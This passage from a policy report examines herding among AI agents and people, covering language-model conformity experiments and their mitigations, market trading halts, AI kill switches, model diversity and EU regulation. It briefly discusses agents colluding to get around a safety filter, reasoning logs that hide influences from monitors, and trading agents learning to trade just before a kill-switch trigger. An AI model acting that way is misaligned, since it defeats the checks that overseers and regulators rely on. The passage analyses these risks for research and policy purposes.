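OpenAI could recognise that problem by reading conversations, but a breach of a rule against making views more uniform might not show in any single conversation. Each answer could be balanced and polite while a million similar answers push people the same way. To test compliance, a developer would have to compare the opinions of many users over time with those of people who had used a different model or none. Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment shows that such a trial is possible, but it followed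 one topic that the researchers had chosen in advance.

### Testing groups and reducing conformity

When AI agents respond to one another, developers also need to test them together. Large groups can settle on choices that their members would not favour alone, and teams can neglect problems that a single agent would deal with. Hashemi and colleagues' version of the Music Lab could be a template for a routine test.

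The test used 12,960 agents per model, which is affordable for a large developer. But every population ran on a single model, and the agents could not talk to each other or gain anything by agreeing. Hashemi and colleagues warn that communication and incentives to agree could make even capable models more prone to herding. They also found that the songs' popularity appeared in every log of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so a monitor might sometimes spot herding as it happens. Such monitoring would not be reliable, because other research has found that a suggested answer can influence a model's reasoning without appearing in it.

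Lee and colleagues want platforms to develop audits that test whole groups of agents, to catch cases where the agents work together to get around a safety filter. Such an audit could miss some of the risk if it uses anonymous peers, because *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that how far a model conforms depends partly on which group its peers are said to belong to.

Developers could instead try to make each agent less conformist. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, show that this involves a trade-off. They first asked 23 models to answer questions alone, then told them that several other models all disagreed. When four peers gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned 23% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice exam, 55% on difficult science questions and 71% on factual questions without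 answer options. Models with more knowledge of the subject generally kept more of their correct answers, but larger models did no better than smaller ones within the study's range of 14 to 70 billion parameters.

Hussain and Nielbo then tested six ways to reduce conformity. They measured resistance, which is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, which is how often it accepts a right answer when its own was wrong. The table shows changes in percentage points on the multiple-choice exam for three of the methods.

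| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection, the strongest method from earlier research | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Change an answer only for a reason the model can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reason step by step before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |
| The same, where the answer can be worked out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| The same, where the answer depends on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |

Reflection is worth using only if cases where the model is right and its peers are wrong are about twice as common as the reverse. The second method did no better, although Hussain and Nielbo wrote it to avoid favouring either side. A model can't tell a confident wrong peer from a confident right one, so telling it to be more sceptical makes it doubt both equally.

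Reasoning helps when it gives the model evidence that did not come from its peers. Both of its gains were statistically significant on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can often work out the answer, but neither was significant on the full exam. On the difficult science questions, which these models usually got wrong, reasoning had the same trade-off as the other methods. More capable models could probably benefit on harder questions too.

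Appointing a dissenter does not solve the problem either. One dissenter with the right answer reduced conformity on the exam from 23% to 15%, but adding a second wrong answer, as the Devil's Advocate method does, had no clear benefit.

For tasks with a checkable answer, Hussain and Nielbo recommend that an agent work out its own answer before it sees those of other agents, the same principle as hiding early choices from people. They expect that looking up a source or running a program would help with more kinds of question, but have not tested this. These checks would do little for matters of taste or value. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) notes that much of the research on conformity in language models has used only questions with correct answers, and it separates conforming in order to be right from conforming in order to fit in. Giving models better evidence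 addresses only the first kind of conformity.

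## Safeguards in market rules, law and public monitoring

A developer can change its own feed or chatbot, but it cannot control what happens when its customers and a rival's customers act at once. A regulator can set one rule for everyone. Financial markets have had such a rule, the trading halt, since the 1980s, and researchers have studied it more closely than any other external safeguard.

### Trading halts

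The United States introduced market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 22% in a day. A committee led by Nicholas Brady had recommended them. According to BloombergQuint's *Do 'Circuit Breakers' Calm Markets or Panic Them?*, the committee said a halt would give traders time to think, inhibit panic and publicise the imbalance between buyers and sellers, which might attract investors looking for bargains. In the terms of the 1992 cascade model, a halt gives new information time to reach traders before they make further decisions.

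The current rule compares the S&P 500 share index with its previous day's close. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy dates the rule's thresholds to 2013.

| Fall since previous close | Index level, if it closed at 5,000 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | All US exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 4,350 | A further 15-minute halt |
| 20% | 4,000 | Trading ends for the day |

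The two shorter halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. Because the rule compares the index with the previous day, it stops trading during sudden falls but not slow ones. An index that lost 6% a day for five days would be down 27% without triggering a halt.

Market-wide halts are rare. According to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020), the only one before 2020 came in October 1997, under an older version of the rule. The pandemic then triggered four between 9 and 18 March 2020. Evidence on how the present US thresholds work in practice therefore comes from those four halts, all during the same crisis.

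The main objection to trading halts is that they may cause the rush to sell that they are meant to stop. An investor who needs cash today and sees the index down 6% has a reason to sell before a halt stops trading. Her sale pushes the index closer to the threshold, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell, as in a bank run. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues compared a model market with a circuit breaker to an identical one without. In the market with the breaker, volatility rose sharply and trading surged as prices neared the threshold, which made a halt more likely. The breaker also generally lowered share prices, MIT Sloan reports. Chen and colleagues found support for the model in market data and concluded that halts can leave investors better or worse off overall.

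Other studies found no rush to trade before a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges studied the March 2020 halts and found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before them. After trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The federation represents the exchanges that operate these halts, so it has an interest in the result. But Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, reached a similar result from 3,271 brief interruptions on two European trading venues, where trading slowed as the trigger approached. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives a more mixed account of March 2020. Volatility rose immediately after markets reopened, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest.

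Part of the disagreement may be about cause and effect. Bad news can make prices volatile and also push them towards the threshold, so volatility near a threshold does not prove that the threshold caused it. The European interruptions were also short, so traders had less reason to fear being unable to trade.

The design of trading halts probably matters a good deal. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts that paused trading after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. Once trading resumed after the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market. The authorities suspended the system after four days, and critics blamed it for feeding the panic. A small study, *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020), looked at shares that hit their own daily price ceilings during a market collapse.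 By one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of triggering a market-wide halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, proposes tying halts to volatility and calculates that this would weaken their pull.

Trading halts also take effect whether a fall is caused by herding or justified by bad news. Chen asked after March 2020 whether it had been necessary to pause the market so often during "a major fundamental shock". A pause gives investors who are copying one another time to look at the evidence, but it mostly delays the adjustment when the evidence justifies lower prices. If investors all consult the same AI model during the 15-minute pause, they may resume trading with the same opinion and more confidence in it.

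### Limits for AI agents

In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's Sintra forum in June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research, not as a rule or formal proposal. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

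Ordinary trading halts already stop AI agents that trade shares on an exchange, because they apply to every trader. A new measure would add protection in other situations, such as trading outside the exchanges. In his 2026 speech *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warned that AI could bring fast automated trading to private and fragmented markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well. He also warned that regulators may find it difficult to follow how agents interact in real time.

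The other is a crisis in which regulators want to stop a faulty model but let everyone else carry on. They would have to know which orders came from that model. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions still need ways to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

Switching off AI agents could also leave sellers without enough buyers, if the agents do most of the buying when prices fall. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could themselves threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Switching the agents off might make that problem worse. A kill switch with a predictable trigger could also have a magnet effect, because an agent trained to make money might learn to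 trade just before the trigger.

A freeze on withdrawals is the banking equivalent of a trading halt, but customers who fear a freeze have good reason to withdraw early. Some institutions have taken the milder step of restricting outside software's access to customers' accounts, according to Business Quarter.

There is still some time to work this out. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of the financial firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions under human control, and 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Breeden warned that this could change quickly and that having a person approve every action is unlikely to be realistic.

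### A variety of models and providers

A trading halt interrupts herding that has already begun. Having people use different models is supposed to make herding less likely, because they should make different mistakes.

Suppose each model has a 1% chance in any year of a fault that makes its users sell everything. If all firms use one model, there is a 1% chance each year that they all sell together. If they divide equally among five models with independent faults, the chance of all five failing in the same year is one in ten billion. The chance that at least one fails rises to 4.9%, but usually only a fifth of the firms would sell. Using several models therefore makes small sell-offs more common and a market-wide one much rarer, which lowers the expected damage if damage grows more than in proportion to the number of sellers.

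No single firm has much reason to provide this benefit. A fund that chooses the second-best model to differ from other funds bears the cost of that model's weaker advice, while most of the gain in stability goes to others. This is also an externality, which gives regulators a reason to intervene.

The calculation depends on the faults being independent. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a monograph they describe as preliminary, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) explain how that independence can disappear among agents built on the same foundation model (a large general model that many products share). Sharing a model creates a minimum level of system-wide risk that adding more agents does not reduce. They also find that when agents respond to one another, deference between them multiplies any disturbance. If deference increases when markets are under stress, the agents start to move together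 even without a common shock.

A simplified version shows how strong this could be. Let each agent's decision equal its own judgement plus a fraction *d* of the average decision. Any movement in the average judgement then grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − *d*)

The average of 100 agents' independent judgements typically varies only a tenth as much as one agent's judgement. If *d* is 0.2, the average decision varies an eighth as much. If stress raises *d* to 0.9, the variation in the average judgement is multiplied by 10, so the average decision varies as much as a single agent's would alone, and the benefit of having 100 different models is lost.

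Nobody knows whether deference among real trading agents would rise that far. Language models seem to copy one another more when their own evidence is unclear, as it usually is in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and leave calibration to future work.

Funds that use different models can also trade alike because they are in the same financial position. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds in several countries that use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in government bonds. Market intelligence suggests that some of these funds contributed to a rise in French bond yields when they reduced their borrowing, although there was little spillover to other markets. A fund that has to repay a loan must sell assets regardless of what its software recommends, so more varied software would not have helped much. Limits on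 borrowing would address that risk more directly.

Variety among agents could even create problems. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, imagine an electricity market run by AI agents. The risks they list include herding, tacit collusion, and chaotic price movements caused by differences between the agents. They don't estimate how likely any of these risks is.

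Nagaraj and Lee propose limiting how much the financial system depends on any single foundation model before trouble starts. This strengthens the case for variety in the underlying models, since five brands built on the same model would not provide it. A regulator could cap the share of trading that relies on one model, or require large firms to keep a second one ready. The monograph gives no basis for choosing the cap. A cap also would not prevent deference, because agents built on different models can still follow one another. Reducing deference calls for something closer to Hussain and Nielbo's recommendation that agents work out their own answer before seeing anyone else's.

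### European law on systemic risk and manipulation

Outside finance, the most relevant rules in force are European. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, each must assess the systemic risks its service creates, including harm to elections, public debate, public health and mental well-being. It must consider how its recommender system and any coordinated fake accounts contribute to these risks, take proportionate steps to reduce them, and submit to an independent audit. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

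This is the closest existing law comes to a duty to prevent herding, because it covers accidental as well as deliberate effects on a whole population. But the company writes its own assessment, and the law does not define how much uniformity is too much. These duties apply to a chatbot only if the Commission designates it or part of it, such as its search function. The Act also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. This option may do little for people who have already used the algorithmic feed, because in the X experiment switching it off did not change their opinions back.

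The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading account verification, an inadequate archive of advertisements and a failure to give researchers access to public data. None of these charges concerned the feed's influence on opinion, but two investigations come closer to that question. The Commission opened one into TikTok in December 2024, over risks to elections, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote. In January 2026 it extended an existing investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender, including a planned move to one based on Grok. The Commission can find a breach of these duties by showing that a company failed to assess or reduce a risk properly, which is easier than proving that a feed changed an election.

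The EU's AI Act contains a ban that has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four things follow:

1. The technique materially distorts the behaviour of a person or group.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
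4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers effects as well as intentions, but only when a system uses one of the forbidden techniques. A popularity chart doesn't use one, and neither does a chatbot that gives millions of people the same mistaken answer without deception. Covert persuasion might also fall outside the ban. Velez and colleagues instructed a chatbot to argue covertly against basic income. This was deceptive, but it moved opinion so little that a regulator would struggle to show that it had distorted anyone's decision, let alone harmed them. A small shift in many people can matter to a population and still not meet a test designed around serious impairment.

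The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with manipulation at an earlier stage. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in particular, including harmful manipulation, which the code defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's duties apply either way. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers that break them.

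The word "strategic" points to deliberate steering rather than accidents. Tests before release also measure how persuasive a model is in conversation, but evidence suggests that a source's reach and how much people already rely on it matter at least as much. A developer cannot fully measure those until the public is using the model.

### Monitoring what people and agents do

Outsiders can notice a population becoming more uniform only if they can see what people were shown and what they then chose. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. The detailed rules for this access took effect in October 2025. The most useful data would come from the companies' own randomised tests. Chatbot logs are harder to share because people tell chatbots about their health, money and families.

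In finance, a simple indicator would be the number of models that firms effectively rely on. Suppose one model guides 60% of trading and two others guide 20% each. A standard measure of concentration squares and adds the shares, then divides 1 by the result:

1 / (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 2.3

The market is as concentrated as one divided equally among 2.3 models. If all three models are versions of one foundation model, the figure is actually 1. A regulator would therefore also have to find out what the models are built on and check whether firms' trades are becoming more alike.

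Central banks are also starting to run stress tests with simulated agents. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank that began in 2026 and is still under way. The banks will have language models and rule-based programs manage investment portfolios in the same simulated market, and will look for conditions that make the systems' decisions more or less alike. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank of England had told members of parliament in April that its tests would focus on herding, and had rejected their charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

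Simulated traders may be too steady for this purpose. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models kept prices near an asset's underlying value, showed little tendency to form bubbles and varied less in their strategies than people do. A test using only such agents could miss a panic that starts among people and spreads to their software. It might also understate the variety of real agents, which firms will adapt with their own data and instructions. The Bank has run exercises in which real financial firms respond to a crisis over several rounds, learning what the others did as they go. Adding AI agents to one of these exercises would make for a more realistic test.

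Nagaraj and Lee are sceptical about how much monitoring can achieve. They prove that if a harmful event is irreversible, watching the system more closely while it runs does not change the probability that the event eventually happens. However, the proof assumes that intervention cannot stop the irreversible step itself. That assumption is reasonable for a payment that has already left the country, but an exchange can often refuse a share order before it goes through, and most price falls are reversible anyway. The result is a good reason to put the strictest controls before actions that nobody can undo, but a weaker reason to give up on monitoring elsewhere.

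### Acting on a warning without steering the herd

A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that if the Bank saw a problem, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. That could work for a slow rise in dependence on one model, but in a run that lasts minutes, only an automatic rule written beforehand can take effect in time. Learning from an event takes even longer. US regulators asked for an official study of the March 2020 halts six months afterwards, and the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) arrived a year after the halts.

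Slower warnings have a different problem, which is that most of them may be wrong. Suppose dangerous herding builds up in one quarter out of 50, and an indicator gives a warning in 90% of those quarters but also in 10% of the others. Only about one warning in six would be correct. A regulator who restricted trading or changed people's feeds after every warning would usually be interfering when there was no danger. It makes more sense for a warning to trigger a mild step, such as a demand for data or a closer test, and to reserve stronger measures for cases where the data or test confirms the danger.

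Any authority strong enough to stop a herd could also try to direct one. A trading halt carries little risk of this because its thresholds are public and it does not tell anyone what to buy. The risk is greater with Breeden's suggestion that researchers explore building public policy objectives into trading agents. If every agent were instructed to support government bonds in a crisis, the government could steer the market in its own favour. Because the agents would share the instruction, they would also all make the same mistake if it was wrong. On social media, even requiring bridging-based ranking would mean that the state had chosen which kind of post succeeds.

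The Digital Services Act includes some protection against such abuse. In a serious crisis affecting public security or health, the Commission can require the largest platforms to act, but only on the recommendation of a board of national regulators and initially for up to three months. The Commission must publish its decision, and the platform chooses the specific measures. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, though a ruling may take years.

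Independent researchers could check more quickly whether a company or a government was steering people, but national regulators decide who gets access to platforms' internal data. The Act requires those researchers to be independent of commercial interests, but not of government.
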